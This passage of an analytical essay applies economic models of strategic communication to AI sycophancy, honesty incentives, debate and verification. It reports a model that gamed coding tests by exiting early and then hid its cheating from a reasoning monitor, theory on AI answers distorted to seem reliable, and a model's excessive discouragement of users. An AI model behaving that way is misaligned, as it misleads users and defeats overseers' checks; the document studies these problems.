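Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two chatbots, both built on Llama-3-8B. Participants shopped with a list of requirements and rated the chatbot immediately afterward. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirements. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

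| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet they rated it about as highly as users of the second chatbot rated theirs, so immediate ratings couldn't be used to distinguish a harmful adviser from a helpful one. Users' satisfaction was significantly related to how good their decisions were with the second chatbot, but not with the first.

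The effect extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the untrained model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained with hindsight 0.50. On a measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the same models scored 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 respectively, so hindsight reduced sycophancy only slightly.

The simulation can make random errors and still favor honesty. Suppose the chatbot's reward is +1 for a good purchase and −1 for a bad one, and the simulation gets the outcome wrong with probability e. The average reward for falsely claiming that a television has 8K is then 2e − 1, while the reward for telling the truth is 0 because the user buys nothing. Honesty has the higher average reward whenever e is below one half, although its advantage shrinks as e increases.

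Systematic errors in the simulation are more dangerous. Liang and colleagues' data recorded whether a television had 8K resolution, but nobody has a list of which business plans will succeed. A simulation that wrongly let most flawed plans succeed would reward a model for praising all of them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of events.

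A developer could use the language model's own predictions as the simulation. This would reward the model for giving advice that matched those predictions, though it wouldn't make the advice more accurate than they are. Strong approval training could remove information about those predictions from the advice.

Ratings given in hindsight can also miss the harm a chatbot does by discouraging a good choice. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A reward based on such ratings could favour the excessive negativity that Anthropic reported in Claude Sonnet 5. Showing evaluators the outcomes of the options the user turned down would reduce this risk. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the evaluator had full information.

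### An informed chatbot against an uninformed one

Raters in approval training already compare answers. Hörner and Onuchic ask when such comparisons can keep a chatbot honest without an answer key. In their basic model, the true answer is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. One chatbot knows the answer and the other has no information about it. A judge doesn't know which chatbot is which, but has a rough estimate of the answer from general knowledge. In the example here, that estimate is off by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction.

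The chatbots answer at the same time, and the judge picks the one more likely to be informed. Each chatbot gains only by being picked. The judge can rule out any answer more than 0.5 away from their own rough estimate, and all the remaining answers look plausible.

Hörner and Onuchic prove that there is an equilibrium in which the informed chatbot tells the truth and the other draws its answer at random from the whole range, so that its answers have the same spread as true ones. In the example, the judge can rule out the made-up answer 58 per cent of the time and so learns the truth for certain. Otherwise, both answers are equally likely to be true, and the judge picks the wrong one half the time. Overall, the judge picks the informed chatbot 79 per cent of the time. No other way of choosing or of organising a debate would do better, even if the judge could commit to it in advance.

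This equilibrium depends on how the judge settles ties, where both answers look plausible. Answers near the middle of the range look plausible more often than extreme ones, because the judge's rough idea is more likely to be near them.

| Made-up answer | Chance it looks plausible | Chance of being picked if the judge tosses a coin in ties | Share of ties it wins in equilibrium | Chance of being picked in equilibrium |
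|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 1 or −1 | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

If the judge broke ties by tossing a coin, the uninformed chatbot would do best to answer 0, which is what the judge would have guessed without any evidence. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as sycophancy, and it is the same pandering that Ottaviani and Sørensen found in experts who want to seem competent. But a judge who expected this pandering would start to distrust answers near 0, so an uninformed chatbot that always gave them would lose its ties.

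To remove the incentive to pander, the judge must favour the more extreme answer in ties just enough to offset its being plausible less often. The uninformed chatbot then has the same 21 per cent chance of winning whatever it says, so safe answers no longer give it an advantage. This doesn't make the judge less accurate, because the two answers in a tie are equally likely to be true.

Favouring extreme answers gives the informed chatbot no reason to exaggerate. The true answer always looks plausible to the judge, but an exaggerated one may not. If the truth is 0.5, for example, an answer of 0.9 would look plausible only 60 per cent of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the ties the chatbot wins by exaggerating never make up for the times its answer looks implausible.

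In the theory, hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that chatbots invent, all come from the uninformed chatbot. In the basic model, they are as varied as true answers and don't lean towards what the judge expects. They become safer and more sycophantic when true answers cluster around the middle, or when the judge already trusts one chatbot more. If the judge thinks one chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of being the informed one, that chatbot avoids answers beyond 2/3 in either direction when it is uninformed. Its less trusted rival still uses the whole range when uninformed. Researchers could test this by telling raters which company made each chatbot and checking whether the better-known company's errors are more conventional.

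One way actual approval training differs from this model is that both answers may come from the same language model, and then they often rest on the same knowledge. Hörner and Onuchic show that chatbots can still tell the truth when both have imperfect information, provided one knows more than the other. If neither knows anything, favouring the more extreme answer only rewards more extreme fabrication. The theory fits better when only one of the answers comes from a web search.

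When two answers tie, raters would also have to favour the less expected one, by an amount that depends on how much they know. Sharma and colleagues found that raters lean slightly towards agreement when other things are equal, which is the opposite of what is needed. Replacing the judge's choice with a score for how credible each answer looks wouldn't help, because tied answers would get equal scores, which Hörner and Onuchic point out has the same effect as tossing a coin to choose between them.

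### Competition between differently biased models

Unlike Hörner and Onuchic, who rely on differences in the models' information, Collina and colleagues rely on differences in their objectives. In their example of a doctor and drug companies, the biases cancel because the doctor's objective is a weighted average of the models' objectives, meaning it lies in their convex hull. With two companies, each model's objective might be the doctor's plus 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and minus 0.3 when the doctor prescribes the rival's. The average of the two objectives is then exactly the doctor's.

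The proof that competition then works is short. If any company in any equilibrium switched to answering as a perfectly aligned model would, the doctor would learn the best treatment and prescribe it. No company gains by switching in equilibrium, so the average of the companies' payoffs would be no higher after the switch. That average is the doctor's own payoff, so the doctor must already do at least as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model. If the average differs from the doctor's objective by up to ε in any situation, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε.

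Approval training may well produce a bias that every model shares, and averaging doesn't cancel a shared bias. If both models instead gained 0.3 whenever a user went ahead with a plan, every weighted average would contain the same 0.3. The theory allows subtracting a constant, which reduces the largest error to 0.15, but the guarantee would still fall 0.3 short on a scale from 0 to 1.

Collina and colleagues tested how easily a weighted average can match a user's values. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under up to 100 rewordings of it, representing imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted average matched the user substantially better than any single model. The same was true for film ratings and for people's answers to opinion polls.

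A weighted average can't do worse than the best single model in such a test, because it can put all its weight on that model, so only the size of the improvement is evidence. Rewording a prompt may also produce more varied errors than real training does. If 100 models have independent errors of typical size 1, their simple average has an error of about 0.1, but averaging does not reduce an error that all 100 share. Taking many answers from one model has the same limitation, because they share whatever slant its training produced.

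Collina and colleagues also consider a user who tries all the models and then uses only the best. Companies competing to be chosen must then offer nearly as much as an aligned model would, provided the user's interests are still near the convex hull. This works only if the user chooses the model that leads to the best decisions. In Liang and colleagues' study, participants rated the chatbots right after their conversations and gave the one that left them worse off a slightly higher score than the one that helped.

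## Whether checking answers restores informative statements

Crawford and Sobel's adviser can convey so little because the receiver can't check any of what it says. If the receiver can check, even an adviser that wants the highest rating for every plan may end up revealing exactly how good each one is. But this only works if the adviser can easily prove its claims and the receiver notices when it leaves something out. Checking some answers more than others can also create sycophancy, even in a model that gains nothing from agreement.

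### When proof is free

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and claim on a guarantee. If he promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer would presume that a box with no label is empty.

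The same reasoning applies to an adviser. Suppose a plan is equally likely to deserve a rating of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the adviser can either prove the true rating or stay silent. If the adviser stays silent, the receiver rates the plan at its average value given what the silence implies.

| Plans the adviser is silent about | Rating after silence | Plans it would rather prove |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 2 and 3 |
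| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. At each step, advisers with the best plans among those still undisclosed gain by disclosing their ratings, which makes silence a worse sign about the rest. This happens however large the conflict of interest is, whereas in cheap talk an adviser who always wanted a 3 could convey nothing about a plan's rating.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant. An equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the salesman also exists, but Milgrom dismisses it as unnatural because the buyer would have to disregard even precise and proven facts.

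Grossman noted that many claims can't be proved. A doctor can prove where he trained, but not that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody has defined "best". A verdict that a business plan is sound has the same problem. Grossman's alternative is a warranty. A car maker who can't prove a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will suspect a maker who offers less than full cover. Chatbots don't normally come with a promise to compensate users for bad advice.

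Proving part of a claim can still make the rest more credible. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, describes a firm with jobs in finance and accounting. Half the applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. Every applicant values the finance job at 2 and the accounting job at 1. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one. A degree proves that an applicant is skilled but not in which field.

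Talk alone gets nobody hired, because unskilled applicants would say the same things. A degree alone doesn't either, since the firm would pick the wrong job half the time and lose 0.5 on average. Talk and a degree together can get applicants hired. Analysts and accountants both show their degrees. Analysts then ask for finance, while accountants ask for accounting half the time and finance the other half. The firm hires everyone with a degree who asks for accounting, and half of those who ask for finance. Either request is then worth 1 to an accountant, so accountants have no reason to stop asking for accounting. Similarly, a user who can check a plan's arithmetic and sources may learn something from the parts of the advice that can't be checked. But Wu's equilibrium depends on accountants being indifferent between the two requests, which is as delicate a condition as the indifference of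 Lipnowski and Ravid's think tank.

### What keeps an adviser silent

Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, sets out a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which proving a value costs c. The adviser proves every value above a threshold T, where

T − c = average of all values below T

If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T is 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the adviser is silent about the worst fifth of plans. With a cost of 0.5 or more, the adviser is silent about all of them.

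Unravelling also stops if the adviser might have no evidence. Smith explains a 1985 model by Dye in which this happens with probability p, and an adviser without evidence has no way to show that it has none. Advisers with bad news can then hide among those with no news. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Smith's equation for the threshold gives

T = √p / (1 + √p)

If advisers lack evidence a quarter of the time, those who have it hide the worst third of values. If they lack it only 1 per cent of the time, those who have it still hide the worst 9 per cent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and the paper finds that such a seller always withholds something.

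This is a serious problem for language models because they really do lack evidence on many questions. When a chatbot doesn't mention an objection to a plan, the user can't tell whether it knew of one.

A third obstacle is that listeners have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts about a product. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer should assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a plan has ten features, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, and an adviser truthfully describes the best three, which average 0.82. A rational reader would estimate that the other seven average about 0.36 and the whole plan 0.5. A reader who treats the three as typical would overrate the plan by 0.32. The reader still learns something, because the third-best score is an upper limit on the other seven.

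People often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly anticipated how receivers would react, so they had good reason to withhold unfavourable information.

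### When false claims are costly but possible

Most claims are harder to check than a count of apples, but not impossible to check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a sender who can say anything but is penalized more for bigger lies, perhaps because an auditor checks some reports and fines the sender for errors. In the main example, the sender has Crawford and Sobel's fixed bias b and also loses k × (claim − truth)². This is cheap talk when k is zero, and the sender comes close to telling the truth as k grows very large.

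In between, the sender exaggerates and the receiver corrects for it. For plans below a cut-off, each quality has its own claim, so the receiver can recover the truth exactly. The amount of exaggeration is

claim − truth = (b/k) × (1 − e^(−k × claim/b))

which starts at zero for the worst plan and rises towards b/k. Take a bias of 0.25, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and a k of 1. A plan worth 0.51 then gets a claim of 0.75. The sender would save the cost of lying by claiming 0.51, but the receiver, who expects exaggeration, would read that as 0.29.

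This kind of exaggeration can't continue to the top of the scale, because the sender runs out of higher claims. In the example, all plans above about 0.66 get the maximum claim of 1, and the receiver learns only that they are in roughly the top third. Even so, the messages remove 96 per cent of the receiver's initial variance. When k is 0.1, the cut-off falls to 0.12 and the messages remove only about a third of the variance. If the bias is 0.5, the messages are completely uninformative for any k up to 0.25.

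Lying costs therefore make Crawford and Sobel's result much less bleak. Lying costs also explain inflated language, which cheap talk can't easily explain because a cheap-talk message means only what listeners take it to mean.

Kartik points out that gullible listeners have a similar effect to lying costs. If a share q of receivers believe every claim, the sender behaves as if k were q/(1 − q), which is 1 when half of them are gullible. Unlike lying costs, though, gullible listeners give the sender a reason to make the claim that brings their rating closest to its ideal, rather than the true one. If the bias is large enough, that is the maximum claim for every plan.

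A developer could penalise lying by checking a random sample of answers and making the penalty proportional to the square of the error. For a given sender, checking one answer in ten with a penalty weight of 10 gives the same expected penalty as checking every answer with a weight of 1. But this works only if the model can't tell which answers the developer is able to check. If it can, k is zero for the answers the developer can't check.

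### How checking surprising answers produces sycophancy

Users are more likely to check an answer if it surprises them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that this habit can make sycophancy a company's best policy even if nobody rewards agreement.

In the model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, perhaps by publishing its mathematics scores. A user asks about something else, such as tax or law, where the AI may be less reliable. The user doesn't know whether it is, and the company wants the AI to look as reliable there as advertised. An AI that is as good as advertised reports its honest best estimate. For a weaker AI, the company chooses in advance a rule that turns the honest estimate into an answer, and the user knows the rule. The rule must give higher answers for higher honest estimates.

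An honest estimate combines the user's starting expectation with the AI's own evidence:

honest estimate = expectation + β × (evidence − expectation)

Good evidence deserves more weight, so β is higher for a more reliable AI. Its answers tend to be further from what the user expected and closer to the truth.

Suppose a user expects a house to sell for $500,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000. Cheng and Reshidi's main numerical example uses a β of 0.97 for the advertised AI and 0.3 for the weaker one. If the weaker AI finds evidence pointing to $667,000, its honest estimate moves 30 per cent of the way there, to $550,000. Its honest estimates typically differ from the user's expectation by about $55,000 and miss the truth by about $84,000. The advertised AI's honest estimates typically differ from the user's expectation by about $98,000 and miss the truth by about $17,000.

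After reading the answer, the user checks it with probability α, which may depend on how surprising it is. A check reveals the true price. The company wants to maximise the average log-odds that the user ends up assigning to the AI being as good as advertised. Cheng and Reshidi prove that this is the same as minimising a loss with three parts:

loss = D(answers, advertised answers) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (answer − honest estimate)²] / (2v)

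The first part measures how far the distribution of the weaker AI's answers is from that of the advertised AI's. It matters even if the user never checks, because timid answers suggest a weak AI. The second is the average effect of being checked. Even an honest answer from the weaker AI tends to miss by more than the advertised AI's would, so each check lowers the log-odds by an average of D₀, which is 9.6 in the example. The third is the further drop from a check if the company has moved the answer away from the honest estimate. A given distortion lowers the log-odds more when v, the variance of the advertised AI's errors, is smaller.

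Honest reporting is never the best policy for the weaker AI. A tiny distortion adds almost nothing to the third part, which grows with the square of the distortion, while the other two change in proportion to it. Honesty could therefore be optimal only if the risk of being checked exactly cancelled the gain from imitation at every possible answer. This is impossible because answers further from the user's expectation suggest the advertised AI more strongly, without limit, while the average penalty when an honest answer is checked is only D₀.

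If the user checks every answer with the same probability a, the second part is the same whatever the company does. The best policy is then to multiply every departure from the user's expectation by a factor k above 1, where

1/k − (β_L/β_H) × k = a × β_L/(1 − β_H) × (k − 1)

Here β_L belongs to the weaker AI and β_H to the advertised one. The left side is the gain from stretching the answers slightly more, and the right side is the extra loss when users check. At k = 1, the gain is positive and the extra loss is zero, so some exaggeration is always worthwhile.

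| How often the user checks | Factor k | Answer when the honest estimate is $550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.80 | $590,000 |
| A quarter of answers | 1.19 | About $560,000 |
| Every answer | 1.06 | $553,000 |

This is the opposite of sycophancy, since the AI overstates how wrong the user is. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of newspapers, where a report names one of two possible facts, a source looks well informed by confirming what readers believe. When answers are estimates, a well-informed source stands out by departing further from what everyone expected.

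Suppose the user hardly ever checks an answer close to $500,000 but checks about a quarter of the surprising ones. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chance of a check is 0.25 × (1 − e^(−10d²)), where d is the answer's distance from the user's expectation in standard deviations. Moving the answer from $550,000 to $540,000 cuts the chance of a check from 23 to 20 per cent. This lowers the second part of the company's loss by about 0.29 and raises the third by only about 0.03.

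The company therefore now aims for a version of the advertised AI's answers in which each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(−D₀α) and rescaled, which favours answers that users seldom check. Sycophancy is certain if this shifts enough weight towards the user's expectation. The shift is large enough if the average of e^(−D₀ × (α − α₀)) over the advertised AI's answers is below √(β_L/β_H), where α₀ is the chance of a check on a completely unsurprising answer. In the example, the average is 0.23 and the threshold is 0.56. The best policy moves about 85 per cent of the weaker AI's estimates towards the user's view. It exaggerates only when the honest estimate is more than about $77,000 from what the user expected, where the chance of a check has stopped rising.

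The theory also predicts that raising the advertised reliability makes each check more damaging, so sycophancy spreads to almost every estimate where surprise increases checking. But sycophancy should fade if the AI is either nearly as good as advertised or extremely weak. An extremely weak AI's honest estimates vary so little that it has to exaggerate them to avoid standing out. So a bigger gap between advertised and actual reliability doesn't always mean more sycophancy. When advertised reliability is very high, answers should lean more towards the user's view on topics where the AI's remaining uncertainty is large compared with how much its honest estimates vary.

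How much information the user loses is less obvious. A user who knew that the AI was the weaker one could recover its estimate exactly, because different estimates always get different answers. But the user doesn't know which AI is answering, so if a quarter of answers get checked, $560,000 could be the advertised AI's honest estimate or the weaker one's exaggeration of $550,000. The answers are slanted by an uncertain amount, but they are not babbling. The assumption that higher estimates get higher answers rules out pooling, where different estimates get the same answer, from the start.

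Cheng and Reshidi test none of this on real models, and some of the assumptions are questionable. The company has to know how weak its AI is on the topic when it chooses its rule. Checking surprising answers is also not always sensible, because in their own model these answers are more likely to come from the better AI, so a user who only wanted an accurate estimate would check them less. It makes sense to check them more if acting on them means abandoning an existing plan, which is often true in practice.

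They conclude that removing rewards for agreement wouldn't remove this incentive and that no way of checking makes the weaker AI honest. But the incentive exists only because users don't know how reliable the AI is on their topic. If companies published accurate reliability figures for each topic, there would be no false impression to protect. Raters who look up only the answers that surprise them could also produce sycophancy more directly, since they wouldn't penalize errors they already believe.

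### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

Developers can avoid selective checking by having a program check every answer. A proof checker comes closest to Grossman's guarantee. It accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so a confident tone doesn't affect the result. The user still has to trust that the formal statement matches the question, and that the model's explanation in ordinary language matches the proof. As in Dye's theory, the user learns little when the model gives no proof, because it may have failed to find one.

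Tests of computer code are weaker, since a program can pass them and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues' model learned to write such programs when only the two simplest tests counted. More capable models have found ways to bypass the tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model in training learned to make programs exit early or skip the tests, so that the system recorded a pass. The model often stated its intention to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to hide its intention while continuing to cheat. The cheating had already made passed tests less informative, and now the model's reasoning revealed less about how it passed them.

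Even a perfect check of the final answer rewards only that answer. Checkable rewards make answers more likely to be right, but Damani and colleagues' results show that these rewards don't by themselves teach the model to admit when it might be wrong.

### Using a second model to help the judge

If a judge can't check an answer alone, a second model might point out where to look. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lies would be easier to expose than to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran an early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with the debate and 60 per cent without it. For model judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

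The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judges therefore had some hard evidence, as Milgrom's buyer does, and each debater could supply what the other left out. Debate may help much less without such evidence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. Debate consistently worked better than having the judge listen to a single model that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

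Theory also gives reasons for caution about adding speakers. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing information is costly, each of two speakers reveals less when the other reveals more, and an extra speaker can leave the listener worse off. When concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, under some conditions each speaker reveals more when the other does. A debate that penalises false claims is therefore more promising than one where the main difficulty is finding and presenting the evidence.

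A dishonest debater can also hide an error in an argument so long that the honest debater can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a scheme in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, but only under assumptions that rule out arguments whose conclusions depend on very small changes in those estimates. The proof is about an idealised game, so it doesn't show that training would find the honest strategy.

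Prover-verifier training uses a weaker model as the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model on school-level maths problems. They sometimes rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier and sometimes for wrong solutions that convinced it, while the verifier learned to tell the two apart. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. Training for correctness alone, by contrast, made solutions harder for people to follow.

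The method makes honest arguments easier to check, which approval training did not do for the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study. But it also produced a model that was better at fooling people, and the training relied on an answer key to decide which solutions were right. The method can therefore help a weak judge follow a strong model on questions where someone already knows the answer. Its value on other questions depends on whether the model still writes arguments that are easy to check.

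### Questions that stay uncheckable

Some answers can't be checked yet. A forecast of next year's sales will turn out right or wrong, but too late for the person who needed it today. Other questions never get a clear answer. Nobody can observe how a business would have done if its founder had followed different advice, and two fair-minded people may always disagree about who was to blame for an argument.

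Honesty learned on checkable questions might still extend to uncheckable ones, because a language model uses the same weights for both. The evidence so far is encouraging but indirect. The benefit of Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence partly carried over to unfamiliar kinds of questions, but those questions all had known answers, which were needed to measure the error.

Strong training might also teach a model to distinguish questions whose answers can be checked from those whose answers can't, much as Williams and colleagues' models learned to distinguish manipulable users from the rest. A maths problem looks very different from a question about who was to blame for an argument, so a model could easily learn to be careful with the first and agreeable with the second. In Kartik's example with a bias of 0.25, the careful messages would remove 96 per cent of the receiver's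 variance and the agreeable ones would remove none.

Researchers could test for this with questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how ongoing clinical trials will turn out. They could train one model for approval alone and another for approval plus correct answers to checkable questions, then record both models' predictions and score them once the results came in. Some prompts would have to include the user's hopes, so that researchers could tell whether the predictions followed those hopes or the evidence. This test would cover questions that become checkable later, but not questions about blame or about advice that nobody took.

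## Whether repeated interaction restores informative statements

A user can't check a forecast of next year's sales today, but in a year they can compare it with the actual sales and decide whether to trust the source again. A speaker who expects more questions therefore has something to lose by misleading people. Economists have worked out when this is enough to make statements informative, and their results range from almost complete honesty to none, because a speaker who wants to be believed later may also gain by hiding the truth now.

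### What a good record is worth

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives. Only reliable behaviour can show that the motives are good, so speakers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Speakers with bad motives have a reason to do the same until they would benefit more from using their reputation to get a lie believed. A long honest record is therefore weaker evidence that a speaker is telling the truth when the speaker has unusually much to gain from lying.

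Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, give an example in which one can calculate the value of credibility. An online seller offers a product to a new customer each round. One product in three is good, and only the seller knows which. A customer who buys gains 1 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while the seller gains 1 from any sale. Without a public record, the seller would recommend everything, and customers would ignore the recommendations and buy nothing.

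Now suppose each buyer leaves a review that is right with probability p, and customers stop listening for a while after a bad review. Lying about a bad product gains the seller 1 and leads to a bad review with probability p, so the loss of future sales worth 1/p is just enough to deter it. But an honest seller also gets a bad review by mistake with probability 1 − p each time it sells a good product. After subtracting these undeserved punishments, its average gain per round is

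1/3 × (1 − (1 − p)/p) = (2p − 1)/(3p)

This is 0.33 with perfect reviews, 0.22 if reviews are right 75 per cent of the time and 0.11 if they are right 60 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the reviews carry no information, so credibility has no value.

Reviews make honesty possible in this example but don't guarantee it. The threat of losing customers leaves the seller indifferent between lying and telling the truth when a product is bad, so there are also equilibria in which it recommends up to half of the bad products. The seller earns the same in all of these equilibria, but the customers' gains shrink to zero as it lies more often.

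Best and Quigley suggest showing customers a summary rating, good or bad, instead of the full history. A website would test the seller's claims against reviews over a long period, without telling customers when the next test was due. Mistaken reviews average out over many sales, so an honest seller would almost always pass. According to the later published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, coarse summaries can support any equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-off cheap talk, without punishments that lower payoffs. The seller's favourite of these equilibria is to recommend every good product and half of the bad ones, which leaves customers with no gain on average, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example.

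Simple learning programs ended up close to that rule in an experiment by Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*. One program played a professor who recommends students and the other a recruiter who hires them, with the same payoffs as the seller and the customer. The professor committed to a rule for 50 students at a time, and the recruiter could see the rule. Over 200,000 rounds, the professor mostly used two rules, one of which was to recommend every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones. The professor earned an average of 0.54 per student and the recruiter 0.06, whereas honest recommendations would have earned each of them 0.33. The recommendations were worth following because the recruiter could see the professor's rule, and repetition only let the programs learn how to use this arrangement.

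### Credibility when nobody learns the truth

A long relationship can support honesty even if the listener never finds out which statements were true. In *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, Margaria and Smolin (2017) give the example of a planner who decides each period which of two regions gets a resource. Each region's representative knows how much good the resource would do there, but wants it even when it would do little. In a single meeting, both would claim a great need and the planner would learn nothing.

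If the planner and the representatives meet many times, the planner can follow the reports in most periods and keep count of what each region receives. When one region gets ahead, the planner ignores the reports and gives the resource to the other until the totals are back on target. A representative then gains nothing in the long run by exaggerating, so neither has a reason to lie. Margaria and Smolin prove that if everyone is patient enough, the planner can make perfectly informed decisions in almost every period.

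The proof works only if speakers don't care at all about the truth. If their payoffs depend on the truth even slightly, they are no longer indifferent between reports, and the best report can be far from honest. The facts must also keep changing, so a user who asked about the same business plan every week would learn nothing, however long the relationship lasted.

Approval training could copy this scheme only by making the total reward independent of what the model says. In Shapira and colleagues' reweighting formula, equal rewards leave the starting model's behavior unchanged. The scheme would therefore preserve any honesty the model already had but wouldn't create more.

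In *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, Jain (2026) considers a speaker who never sees how the listener reacts, though the listener can still count the speaker's messages. For example, a judge could announce that only 30 reports of "guilty" in every 100 cases will lead to convictions, because 30 of the defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who cares only about the number of convictions then gains nothing by accusing the innocent, and may as well accuse the 30 who are guilty. With a quota of 60, the same reasoning supports the rule the prosecutor likes best in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

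This result allows both sides to pass up very small gains. Jain notes that Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos found in 2022 that repetition doesn't help such a speaker when behaviour must be exactly optimal at every point.

Counting how often a sender uses each message can reduce exaggeration in practice. In 2002, a regulator of American securities dealers began requiring brokerages to publish how their recommendations were distributed. Best and Quigley cite studies that found that the share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 per cent and that prices responded more strongly to the remaining ones. A chatbot's developer could publish similar figures. But a chatbot that praised exactly half of all business plans, chosen at random, would pass such a check even though its praise would give users no information about the quality of their plans.

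### Honest advisers who hide the truth

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that a speaker's concern for its reputation can also destroy information. In Morris's theory, the adviser either shares the listener's interests or always wants to push the listener in one direction. An adviser who shares the listener's interests risks looking biased if the evidence points in that direction and the adviser says so.

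Suppose half of all business plans are sound, and an adviser's evidence about a plan points the right way 75 per cent of the time. A frank adviser wants the user to judge plans accurately, while a flatterer wants the user to think as highly as possible of every plan. The user considers each kind of adviser equally likely and later learns whether the plan was sound. If the frank adviser reports its evidence truthfully and the flatterer praises everything, Bayes' rule gives these results:

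| Advice | The plan turns out to be | Chance that the adviser is frank |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Sound | 43% |
| Praise | Flawed | 20% |
| Criticism | Sound or flawed | 100% |

Praise lowers the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be right. A frank adviser with good news about a plan might therefore criticise it anyway, so that the user will listen next time. If the flatterer cares equally about both decisions, the frank adviser in this example starts to withhold deserved praise once the next decision matters about 12 times as much as the present one.

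This strategy defeats itself because, as frank advisers become more critical, praise looks worse for whoever gives it and persuades users less, so flatterers also have less reason to praise. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, present advice conveys nothing. A longer relationship doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one of Morris's examples, there is no final round and the honest adviser is extremely patient, yet the advice can still be completely uninformative.

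Flatterers may also criticise some flawed plans to protect their reputations, and users gradually learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than this loss. Honest advisers would have less reason to hide the truth if they valued truthfulness for its own sake, or if they could later prove what evidence they had seen. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that concern for reputation can sometimes lead unbiased experts to take a deliberately incorrect stance instead of giving the safe answer.

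Morris's theory suggests one way a campaign against sycophancy could backfire. If users or testers treat all praise as a sign of flattery, a developer can improve its model's reputation by making the model harsher about good plans as well as bad ones. Anthropic found similar excessive discouragement in Claude Sonnet 5, though there is no evidence that it has this cause.

### When both honesty and ability are in doubt

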